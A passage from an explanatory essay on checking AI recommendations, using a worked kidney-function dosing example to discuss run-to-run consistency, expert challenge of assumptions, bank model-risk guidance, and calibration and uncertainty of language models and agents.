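Answers also changed when Yorke ran the same setup five times. Even with the setting that should make a model's output most predictable, 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once. These percentages may not apply elsewhere, because GPT-4o is an old model and topics are more open to interpretation than doses. But a hospital can easily run the same patient's case through its system several times, and if the dose changes, the doctor can't tell from the system's average accuracy which answer to use.

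Agreement between runs does not prove a label correct either. On 191 questions, all eight setups agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' choice. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but the setups all used the same model and so could make the same mistakes. Counting only the cases where runs agree can also make a record look better than it is. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, the main setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no label had changed. Readers of an accuracy figure therefore need to know which cases the testers left out.

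Yorke also examined 37 policy documents from the UK and EU. Both the UK and EU documents call for testing, and guidance from the UK's audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently. But the provisions Yorke cites set no common measure of agreement between runs, do not specifically address the effect of dropping disputed cases, and leave many of the measures and pass marks to the organisations that supply or use the systems. Bank rules combine outcome tests with a review of a model's assumptions, so good results alone are not enough.

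A track record may also no longer apply after the supplier updates the model. Yorke did the repeat runs about five months after the main experiment, under a model name that did not specify a fixed version, so some of the differences between setups and repeats may reflect changes to the model. A hospital with a similar arrangement could be relying on test results for a model it no longer uses. It can ask the supplier to keep the version fixed, and it can repeat a sample of the tests after every update.

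### Reasons that people can contest

Many people think that those affected by a decision are owed reasons they can dispute. Mukundan and colleagues discuss an employer that rejects an applicant because a model predicts she would soon leave. The model may be right about most people, but that gives her nothing to dispute. They argue that dignity requires the employer to take her seriously as an individual, and that respecting her autonomy requires giving her an effective chance to challenge the prediction and offer evidence. The practical case is just as strong. If a bank refuses a loan because its records show a debt that the borrower has repaid, the borrower can correct the mistake only if the bank discloses the reason for the refusal.

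In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They emphasise that being justified in believing a result is different from being justified in acting on it.

Durán and Jongsma accept that a system can be reliable without settling what doctors should do. In one of their examples, a reliable system flags a premature baby as being at increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups put safety first, and the system's accuracy is not a basis for choosing between them.

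Durán and Jongsma argue that patients don't need an explanation of the algorithm. Patients need to know what the treatments are, their risks and the alternatives, and a doctor can explain these without knowing how the system ranked the treatments. They say that even a transparent system threatens patients' autonomy when it offers only one option. They add that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain.

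This reply is stronger for patients than for people whom an institution has turned down. The 78-year-old can refuse the full dose, but the job applicant can only dispute the grounds for her rejection. A written explanation may not help her either, if its reasons are not the ones that produced the prediction. The employer could instead show her the facts it used, let her correct them, and have someone with the authority to overturn the rejection reconsider her application and give their own reasons.

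## The view that independent experts should challenge the method and assumptions

Reconsidering one rejected application can correct one mistake, but an employer using an unsuitable method will make the same mistake with the next applicant. Repeating the calculation doesn't help, because even a flawless calculation gives a wrong result if the method is wrong, and repeating it makes people more confident in that result. Supporters of the fifth view would therefore not rely on a recommendation until independent experts had tried to find fault with the method and its assumptions.

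People are badly placed to notice this kind of mistake in their own calculations, because they usually check their work with the same beliefs that made the formula seem suitable. An outsider with no stake in the result is more likely to ask why they used that formula and not another.

### Two formulas, two doses

The 78-year-old weighs 60 kg, and her creatinine was 1.1 mg/dL eight months ago. Doctors have used the Cockcroft-Gault formula since 1976 to estimate creatinine clearance:

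(140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women

(140 − 78) × 60 ÷ (72 × 1.1) × 0.85 ≈ 40 mL/min

The CKD-EPI formula of 2021 estimates a related quantity, the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7, it is:

142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.7)⁻¹·² × 0.9938ᵃᵍᵉ × 1.012

142 × 0.581 × 0.616 × 1.012 ≈ 51 mL/min per 1.73 m² of body surface

The drug's label allows the full dose only above 50, so the choice of formula changes the dose. A system that used CKD-EPI could cite the label and the blood test correctly, make no arithmetic error and still recommend the full dose. A program that applied the label's rule to 51 would reach the same answer.

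The invented label specifies Cockcroft-Gault, so on this blood test the woman does not qualify for the full dose. The label's formula is the right one to use because a cut-off has meaning only on the scale used to set it. *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient* explains that the dose limits for a widely used group of blood thinners use Cockcroft-Gault because the original trials did. In one of those trials, ROCKET AF, patients with a Cockcroft-Gault clearance of 30 to 49 received a reduced dose. Evidence about the right dose for someone at 40 therefore comes from patients whom that formula placed near 40, some of whom CKD-EPI would have sorted differently.

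Comparing 51 with 50 also mixes units. CKD-EPI gives a rate for a standard body surface of 1.73 m², while the label's limit refers to the patient's actual body. If the woman is 160 cm tall, her surface area is about 1.63 m², which converts the figure to about 49. She would need to be about 170 cm tall for it to reach 50. The anticoagulant review calls this conversion necessary but says people often omit it.

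This doesn't make Cockcroft-Gault the better measure of her kidney function. *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* notes that experts no longer recommend it for routine estimates, although drug labels still rely on it. Its creators used data from 249 white men, only 23.7% of whom were over 70, according to *Comparing Actual and Rounded Serum Creatinine Concentration*. The US National Kidney Foundation has advised against using it to choose drug doses. A kidney specialist might reasonably prefer CKD-EPI, but could give this woman the wrong dose by applying it to a limit set with Cockcroft-Gault.

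A reviewer therefore has to know how kidneys work and how the drug's makers set the limit, which can differ between drugs. *Determining Drug Dosing in Adults with Chronic Kidney Disease*, a guide from the US government's kidney research institute (NIDDK), lists several methods behind current labels, including measured clearance and both of these formulas. *Widespread inappropriate prescribing for older people with reduced kidney function* points out that the formulas give different results with increasing age, so the choice matters particularly for older patients.

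### Five kinds of assumption

The formula is only one of the things that the recommendation takes for granted:

| Kind of assumption | Example from the kidney case | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact filled in | Her record mentions no vomiting, so she has had none | Ask her |
| Choice of method | CKD-EPI suits this drug's limit | Find the formula that the label specifies |
| Transfer from another population | A formula based on men, mostly under 70, works for her | Look for tests of the formula in older women |
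| Stability over time | Her creatinine is the same as eight months ago | Repeat the blood test |
| Values hidden in a threshold | Below 50, the risk of too much drug matters more than the risk of too little | Ask who set the limit and which harms they weighed |

Some assumptions are so routine that nobody writes them down. *Comparing Actual and Rounded Serum Creatinine Concentration* describes a standard practice in many institutions of rounding an older patient's creatinine up to 1 when the measured value is lower. They do this because creatinine comes from muscle, so a frail person can have a low level despite weak kidneys. If this woman's new test came back at 0.8, Cockcroft-Gault would give 55 with the measured value and 44 with the rounded one, and her dose would depend on which was used. A doctor who saw only "44" would not know that the creatinine had been rounded.

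Choosing a method includes choosing what to measure. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of using health care spending to represent how much care people need. People with poor access to care spend less, however ill they are, so a model can predict spending accurately and still underestimate their needs. More spending data would not help, because the error is using spending as a measure of need.

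Thresholds contain value judgements even when they look technical. Suppose a bank earns $50 when a customer repays a loan and loses $950 when the customer defaults. It breaks even when the chance of default is 50 ÷ (50 + 950), or 5%, so it refuses anyone above that. The calculation is correct, but it ignores the harm a refusal does to the borrower. A reviewer who knows statistics can check the 5%, but whoever is responsible for the bank's lending policy should decide whether to count that harm.

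### What good results can hide

An unsuitable method will often produce bad results eventually, as defenders of track records might point out, but the recorded results may not reveal the problem. If a health agency counts 1,000 cases of a disease, there may have been 2,000 infections, of which it detected half, or 10,000, of which it detected a tenth. A model built on either assumption can fit the counts perfectly, but the two assumptions call for very different responses. Mukundan and colleagues use case counts to illustrate that more observations of the same kind cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same observations. Testing a random sample of the population could show which assumption is right.

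They make a similar argument about university admissions. Suppose each extra point on an entrance test adds 0.5 points to a student's later performance, and each extra point of school quality adds 0.4. Suppose also that students who score one point higher come, on average, from schools that are half a point better. A model that leaves out school quality will put the effect of each extra test point at 0.5 + (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.7 points. The model may still forecast performance quite well. But some students score low because they went to worse schools, and a university that reads their scores as a lack of ability will misjudge them.

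An ordinary accuracy test may miss this because developers often split one set of records at random into training and test data. Any quirk in how people collected the records then appears in both parts. An expert who knows the schools or the hospital can ask about influences that are not in the data.

### Finding out which assumptions matter

A useful reviewer concentrates on the assumptions that could change the decision, since every method has assumptions and a reviewer who objected to all of them would never approve anything. The reviewer first lists the assumptions independently, because a list from the system will omit any it failed to identify, and then varies them to see how they affect the dose.

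With Cockcroft-Gault, the woman would qualify for the full dose if her creatinine were below about 0.88, if she weighed more than about 75 kg, or if she were younger than 62. Her age is not in doubt and a nurse can weigh her in a minute, so creatinine is the value worth testing again. Her recent vomiting would probably have raised it since the old test, which would push her clearance further below 50. That would be no reason to prefer the full dose, but if her clearance is much lower, even the reduced dose might be too high.

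Varying one item at a time can miss combinations that would change the recommendation. Her clearance would be 46 if her creatinine were 0.95, and 44 if she weighed 66 kg. Neither change alone would alter the dose, but together they would raise her clearance to 51, which would. A solver can search for such combinations automatically once someone has written the rule and the possible values into it.

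When nobody can establish the true value of an assumption, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action remains justified across the whole range the evidence allows. If the reduced dose is right for every plausible creatinine value, the doctor can prescribe it without knowing which value is correct. If the right dose changes within the range, the doctor needs better evidence or a choice that does limited harm either way.

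Checking a result with a second method helps most when the two methods rely on different assumptions. Cockcroft-Gault and CKD-EPI both use creatinine, so if the woman has lost a lot of muscle, both may make her kidneys look healthier than they are. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that either estimate is right. A test based on cystatin C, a protein whose level depends much less on muscle, would be a more independent check.

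The reviewer must also check whether the method is valid for the case. Cockcroft-Gault assumes that creatinine is steady. When someone's kidneys suddenly worsen, creatinine can take days to rise fully, and until it does the formula will overestimate clearance. A week of vomiting is a reason to suspect a sudden decline. Even a new blood test might then need repeating, and the reviewer may have to report that the formula cannot yet estimate her clearance.

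### How bank regulators organise the challenge

US bank regulators have turned this approach into official guidance. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, describes how banks before the 2008 financial crisis relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress, with too little independent challenge. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, responded with guidance known as SR 11-7.

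The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) distinguishes errors in a model from the misuse of a sound one. Applying CKD-EPI to a Cockcroft-Gault limit would be misuse of a sound formula. The main safeguard is effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. This requires incentives, competence and influence. A junior analyst may understand a flaw but lack the standing to stop a profitable product, while a senior manager with that standing may not understand the model or may earn a bonus from it.

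Regulators had reasons not to rely on a model's users to challenge it. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the US deposit insurer's version of the 2011 text, states that users focus on the parts of a model that affect their own results and are less likely to question an outcome that favours them. They may also conclude that a model is safe because its decisions have turned out well for the bank. Doctors do not usually profit from a dose, but a doctor who already favours the full dose has less reason to question a clearance of 51 than a clearance of 40.

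In April 2026 the three agencies replaced the guidance with a shorter version, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring. To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers examine a model's design, including its main assumptions, judgements and choice of data. Where theory is hard to evaluate, they may compare the model with others or use methods that help interpret it. Outcomes analysis is the regulators' term for outcome validation. Monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers or markets change.

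The new version is looser in several respects. The old one called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new one lets the timing depend on the model and its use. In 2011 the regulators said that validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model. They now put more weight on the rigour of the review than on the reviewers' place in the organisation, though they still want challengers to be independent enough to stay objective. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

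SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which can act by itself. The regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit score but not a language model that reads an application and recommends refusal, even if both affect the same borrower. Banks must decide how to control the excluded systems. The American Banker article accepts that the old framework fitted language models badly, but objects that the regulators removed it without a replacement. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, said the regulators planned to ask for public input on banks' use of AI.

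In September 2026, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examining banks' AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC calls these systems "super intelligence", a term that a recent executive order adopted for AI in general.

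Under the OCC's framework, the need for independent validation may grow with the harm a failure could do, regardless of how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. Independent challenge is among the framework's 16 components. But the law firm Morrison Foerster stresses in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. The older principles "may be instructive", and a bank may adapt how independent its testing is. An examiner can therefore ask who challenged the AI system's assumptions, but the framework does not require the bank to have had them challenged.

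Guidance does not guarantee a real challenge. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, 12 years after SR 11-7 took effect. The Federal Reserve's review found that after one of the bank's models showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, the bank changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits. This lowered the reported risk but not the actual risk. The bank had based the change partly on a consultant's study, so hiring an outsider was not enough, and someone also needed the authority to reject a convenient assumption.

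### Separating evidence from assumptions

US intelligence agencies address this problem by setting standards for how analysts write. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts largely presumed that the country had active weapons programmes and interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit. Congress later required common standards for analysis, which the Director of National Intelligence set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

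The directive requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements. It defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgements as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts must state an assumption explicitly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They must also explain the implications if it is wrong and, where appropriate, identify signs that would change their judgement. Under a separate standard, they should consider alternative explanations.

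A dosing recommendation in this form might read as follows. The evidence is that the woman's creatinine was 1.1 eight months ago and that the label requires a Cockcroft-Gault clearance above 50. The assumption is that her creatinine has not fallen since. The judgement is that she should have the reduced dose, and a new result below 0.88 would change it. A pharmacist could quickly find the weak point in this version, whereas the original recommendation presented "her clearance is above 50" as a fact.

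Labeling assumptions makes them easier to challenge but doesn't ensure that anyone will. An author can label the obvious assumptions and miss the one that matters, particularly if everyone in the field shares it. A language model's list of assumptions may not even reflect what it relied on.

### Whether AI systems can do the challenging

Language models could look for bad assumptions when experts are scarce, but models often accept false premises. In 2025 Omar and colleagues gave six models 300 short clinical cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or disease that does not exist. The models repeated or elaborated on the invention in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. An instruction to be careful about doubtful information reduced the average from 66% to 44%. The models are now old, and current ones may do much better, but the experiment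 still illustrates why a challenger has to question the case description before reasoning from it. Many medical exams do not test this, because their questions give the candidate true facts.

Even when all the data are real, a conclusion can also depend on how they are analysed. In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had made different, mostly defensible choices about which statistical model to use and which other influences to adjust for. A reader of any single report would have had little idea how much its conclusion depended on those choices.

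AI analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same data. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had language models independently test given hypotheses on three datasets, varying the model and the outlook the prompt told it to adopt. Another AI system screened the analyses for faulty methods. The analyses that passed still differed widely, often leading to opposite conclusions about whether the hypothesis had support, and changing the model or the prompt's outlook shifted the results. An organisation that relies on one AI analyst may therefore get one of several defensible answers, depending partly on the wording of the request.

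The same behaviour can be useful, because a bank can run 29 AI analyses in an afternoon and see which choices lead to different answers, whereas recruiting 29 teams takes months. An expert can then spend an hour on the two or three choices that matter. But the bank should not treat the majority answer as correct, or let staff run analyses until one gives the answer they want.

Software can also expose assumptions while a person is making a decision. Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), in *Criticality*, interviewed five professionals who make or advise on business decisions, and three raised the need to see assumptions and alternatives. One wondered where a model's range of 34% to 42% had come from and whether it was made up. The researchers then built a tool that divides a model's reasoning into eight editable parts, including purpose, assumptions, inferences and consequences. The tool also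 searches the supplied documents for evidence on each claim and marks that evidence as supporting, neutral or contradictory.

Thirteen people used both this tool and ChatGPT 5 Pro for decisions based on documents. Raters who did not know which system each person had used gave higher marks to the written justifications from the new tool. This is encouraging, but the study was small, the tool's developers ran it, and a better justification is not necessarily a better decision. Four of the five professionals interviewed also preferred the tool to recommend a specific action rather than ask them a question. This is a concern because a person who accepts every suggested correction is still trusting the model, through its criticism instead of its original answer.

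### Too few experts, and experts who agree

The practical objection to this view is that there are not enough independent experts. A hospital cannot assemble a kidney specialist, a pharmacist and a statistician for every prescription, but it can have them review a method once and then use that method for thousands of patients. They might decide that the hospital will use Cockcroft-Gault for this drug, with a creatinine test from the past month, and never while a patient is acutely ill. To check an individual case, a nurse or a simple program then only has to confirm that it meets those conditions.

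Expert review works well for a fixed formula but badly for a language model that chooses its method afresh each time. The model might use Cockcroft-Gault for one patient and CKD-EPI for the next, so the experts' approval of one answer would not cover the other. The hospital can avoid this problem by having the model find the patient's values and pass them to an approved calculator. But there may be no such calculator for open-ended advice, such as how to weigh the woman's falls against the danger of too low a dose. Experts can challenge a sample of these recommendations, but they cannot approve the method in advance.

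A successful challenge must also have consequences. Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions keep a "Validity Case" for each consequential claim, linking the evidence and assumptions to the uses they justify. If an independent reviewer finds that the justification fails, the institution would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. Reconsidering past decisions is the most demanding remedy. For example, a hospital that found it had used the wrong kidney formula would have to correct the software and find the patients who had received the wrong dose.

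The more serious objection is that independent experts may share the assumption they are meant to question. Intelligence analysts in several agencies made the same presumption about Iraq, and generations of surgeons agreed on radical mastectomy. An expert with no financial stake in a conclusion may still accept it because they learned it from the same textbook as the author. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve addresses a version of this problem by asking banks to consider the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods, since one error could affect them all.

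Choosing challengers with different knowledge reduces the problem. For the 78-year-old, a second kidney specialist may favour CKD-EPI for the same reasons as the first, while a pharmacist who knows the drug's trials would ask which formula the limit was based on.

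## Does uncertainty in the evidence reach the recommendation?

Even after a pharmacist confirms that the label requires Cockcroft-Gault, the doctor needs to know how likely the dose is to be wrong for this woman. The five views differ on this question because their checks produce different kinds of results. A track record gives an average, such as the share of similar patients who got the right dose. Tracing claims classifies each one as supported or unsupported. A rule-based program shows the conditions its answer depends on, but not how likely they are to hold. Experts can judge how doubtful a method is, but they usually review it once for thousands of patients. A doctor who reads the system's reasons can weigh the doubt in this case only if the reasons still mention it.

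Uncertainty propagation fills this gap. It means working out how doubt about the inputs, the method and the intermediate steps affects the final recommendation.

### Doubt about data, method and missing knowledge

The woman's dose is uncertain for three reasons. Her creatinine result has a margin of error, the formula may be the wrong one for the drug, and nobody knows her current creatinine level because her last test was eight months ago. A second measurement helps with the first problem and checking the drug's label helps with the second, but only a new blood test helps with the third.

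Researchers more often divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise or ambiguity in the task itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data could reduce. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain that the two call for different responses. The system should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request, but if it lacks a fact, it should search for it or pass the case to someone else. A doctor cannot tell from a single confidence figure which of these is needed.

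The review *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* describes another division, between absent and conflicting evidence, that may suit clinicians better. A system might report 60% confidence because the woman has had no recent test, or because she has had two and they disagree. The doctor would order a test in the first case and look for a laboratory error in the second.

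### A 10% error in one blood test

Suppose the true creatinine could have been 10% above or below the reported 1.1 mg/dL. The two formulas then give these estimates:

| Formula | Creatinine 1.21 | Creatinine 1.10 | Creatinine 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockcroft-Gault (mL/min) | 36 | 40 | 44 |
| CKD-EPI (mL/min per 1.73 m²) | 46 | 51 | 58 |

The whole Cockcroft-Gault range is below the label's limit of 50, so this error could not change the dose. But the dose is in doubt with CKD-EPI, because that range includes 50. The two ranges don't overlap. A system that used only one formula would report only one range, and its error bars would not include the uncertainty about which formula to use.

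Simulation handles several uncertain inputs at once. A computer draws a plausible value for each input at random, calculates the clearance, repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the result is above 50. Suppose the creatinine values follow a bell curve around 1.1, with 95% of them within 10% of that value. Almost none of the Cockcroft-Gault results would be above 50, but about 68% of the CKD-EPI results would be. If a system used CKD-EPI and wrote only "full dose", the reader would not learn of the nearly one-in-three chance that the estimate should be 50 or below.

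That simulation still treats the old test as if it were new. If her creatinine could have changed since then, with 95% of plausible values within 40% of 1.1, about 16% of the Cockcroft-Gault results would be above 50. Her recent vomiting makes higher creatinine more likely, which would lower that share. However, the 40% is an assumption, and the simulation can't show whether it is a good one. The results can also be misleading if the simulation draws linked inputs separately. For example, a week of vomiting could both raise her creatinine and lower her weight.

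The label shows which formula to use here, so it would be a mistake to draw the formula at random too and report a blend of the two results. Averaging makes sense only when nobody can resolve the doubt by looking something up.

### Ten steps at 95%

An AI system may take ten steps to recommend a dose, including finding the right record, picking the latest test, reading its units and choosing a formula. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

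Errors often aren't independent. If the system opens the wrong patient's record, most of the later steps will be wrong too. When each of ten steps is 95% reliable, the chance that all ten are right can be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 95%, if they all fail together or not at all.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the exact chance that both succeed:

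p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the steps, from −1 to 1. If two steps are each 95% likely to be correct, the chance that both are correct is 90.25% if they are independent and about 92.6% if ρ is 0.5. With more than two steps, the correlations between pairs are not enough to calculate the chance that all of them are correct.

Multiplying also assumes that a mistake is final. A system that calculates a clearance of 400 might detect that this is impossible and go back. Lin and colleagues measured such recoveries in a simulated household, where a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, had up to 50 steps to complete each task. The first mistake came about a third of the way through on average, and the model's stated confidence in that action averaged 86%. In about 60% of the runs with a mistake, the model later returned to where it had been, but only 10% of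 those runs ended in success, mostly because undoing the damage had used up the steps.

A developer who multiplies confidence across steps will probably use the confidence the model states at each step, which adds another error. Lin and colleagues tested chains of four questions and found correlated errors in one condition. Even in that condition, overconfidence at the individual steps distorted the product about ten times as much as the correlation did.

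### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. This works with any model, but the model generates the number the same way it generates other text, and the number may have no good basis.

A second way to measure confidence uses the model's token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each candidate a probability before it picks one. If "full" gets 95% and "reduced" gets 5%, the 95% is a rough measure of the model's confidence in "full". Many commercial providers don't reveal these probabilities. The probabilities also depend on wording, so a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" although both mean the same. When a model reasons before it answers, a program can read the probability from the wrong part of the text. Yorke warns that the scores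 in the study of parliamentary questions were not necessarily the probabilities of the final labels.

A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from the confidence implied by its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on the same answers and found that the gap depended on the task. In its most extreme results, models' stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by token probabilities.

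The third way is to ask the same question many times. If 17 of 20 answers recommend the full dose, the agreement is 85%. Better versions group answers by meaning, so differences in wording don't count as disagreement. But repetition measures only consistency, so a model that always picks CKD-EPI will give the same answer 20 times out of 20.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models, before any work began, to predict whether each of 100 programming tasks would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

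### Measuring calibration

A confidence figure is calibrated if claims given 80% are true about 80% of the time. To check this, researchers sort a model's answers into bands by stated confidence and compare each band with the results. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra and open conjectures in geometry. The model picked problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and gave a probability for each. After removing unsuitable problems, the researchers had 87:

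| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of problems in each band. Here it is 51 percentage points. The model solved 9 of the problems, which is a remarkable achievement in mathematics, but its forecast was about 54.

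Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An answer given a 90% chance of being right adds 0.81 to the total before averaging if it is wrong and 0.01 if it is right, so lower scores are better. The model scored 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem 50%.

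The stated chances were still useful for ranking problems. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. A mathematician could have used the stated chances to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

A model can also be well calibrated even though its stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence. A vendor who advertises good calibration should therefore also report how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

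### One model, several kinds of confidence

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. When guessing someone's age at death to within one year, they gave themselves a 34.2% chance of being right, but the true chance was 9.6%. This pattern makes stated confidence least useful as a warning on the hardest questions.

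Some newer models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, did worst by far.

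Good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy when telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the same model's confidence had no detectable relation to whether it was right. Across the models in that study, stated confidence was a better predictor of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct. The model that badly overestimated its chances on the conjectures was also a version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

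A hospital therefore has to measure calibration on its own kind of case, with little help from developers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed technical reports on major models released since GPT-4, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found calibration figures in none. Poor calibration may be fixable, since *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that extra training turned most of a model's confident errors into low-confidence ones without making its reasoning less accurate.

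### Confidence over a long task

Agents, which are AI systems that work through many steps with tools, tend to be more overconfident. In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, models reviewed finished software repairs and estimated the chance that each one worked. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of the repairs worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Confidence mostly fell during the work, by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

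Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points. On one task, an ordinary review gave a small, plausible repair an 85% chance of working. The review that looked for bugs gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the required field, and the repair did fail. For GPT, though, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad repairs alike, so a simple numerical correction would have helped more.

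An average over a whole run can hide the steps at which a model's forecasts are most wrong. When Lin and colleagues had an older Qwen model answer questions by searching, its forecast of success was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident throughout, by about 25 points early on and 61 points late, although few of its runs lasted that long. The late overconfidence may partly reflect which runs last longest, since failing runs often continue until the steps run out. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) reports somewhat better results for eight models that controlled agents carrying out physical tasks. Their forecasts started too optimistic and moved towards the actual result as the work went on.

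This suggests an easy way to test any agent's confidence figure, by comparing it with a count of the steps taken so far. On the household tasks, the count separated successes from failures better than the agent's own forecast did (an area under the curve of 0.76, against 0.53). *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes using signals from the whole run to produce a calibrated figure. More information about the task may also help. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their own scores on long specialised tasks, but by less when they had more information.

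### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a percentage. It works with any model that produces probabilities. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* describes the steps for heart disease, and the same steps apply to doses.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients whose correct dose it knows and whose records the developer did not use to train the model. For each patient, the hospital subtracts the probability the model gave the correct dose from 1, so worse predictions get higher scores. It sorts the scores and uses the 90th lowest as a cut-off, say 0.70. A new patient's set then contains every dose with a score of 0.70 or less, meaning a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives the 78-year-old 60% for the full dose and 40% for the reduced one, the set contains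 both. If it gives 85% and 15%, the set contains only the full dose.

Across many patients, such sets will contain the correct dose at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are poor. A set with both doses means the available evidence does not settle which one is correct. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer, recommends closer monitoring or more tests for patients with ambiguous sets.

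The guarantee assumes that the new patients and the 99 earlier ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population under the same conditions. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) tested what happens when they don't. Five models learned to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of a hospital in India, and their sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The sets did so 80% to 98% of the time for other patients from the same records, but only 21% to 25% of the time for 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

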